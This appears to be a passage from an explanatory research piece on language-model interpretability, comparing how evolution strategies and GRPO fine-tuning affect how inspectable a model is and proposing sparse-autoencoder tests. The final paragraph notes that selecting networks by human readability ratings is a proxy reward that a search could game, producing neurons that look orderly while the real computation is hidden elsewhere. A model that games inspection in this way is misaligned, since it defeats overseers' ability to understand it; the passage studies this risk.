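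Researchers disagree about how fractured large models are. Kumar and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, though better coverage in the training data could hide the problem without removing it. Sheppard and colleagues cite newer evidence on both sides. Researchers have found orderly geometric structures for counting and for the days of the week inside language models, yet GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. They also cite a 2026 article by Nick Cammarata, *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

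Comparisons of evolution strategies with GRPO, such as those by Qiu and colleagues and in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, rely on accuracy, changes in output and distances between weights. These measures can't show whether a model's features became easier or harder to identify. Researchers could test this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to label them. They could fit one to the original model and apply it to two tuned versions of equal accuracy, one from each method. If it reconstructed one version's activations less well, the existing labels would be less reliable for that version.

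The dense weight changes of evolution strategies probably make it harder to find out what training changed, whereas after GRPO an inspector can concentrate on the few weights that moved. After evolution strategies, an inspector could first undo the smaller changes, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* did, and study the rest, provided that the resulting model still behaves like the one in use.

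Gradient-free search could also select for readability directly by including people's ratings of how orderly a network looks in its score. Picbreeder's users unintentionally supplied something close to these ratings. However, the ratings would be another proxy reward, and the search might find networks that score well because some neurons look orderly, while the important computation happens elsewhere.
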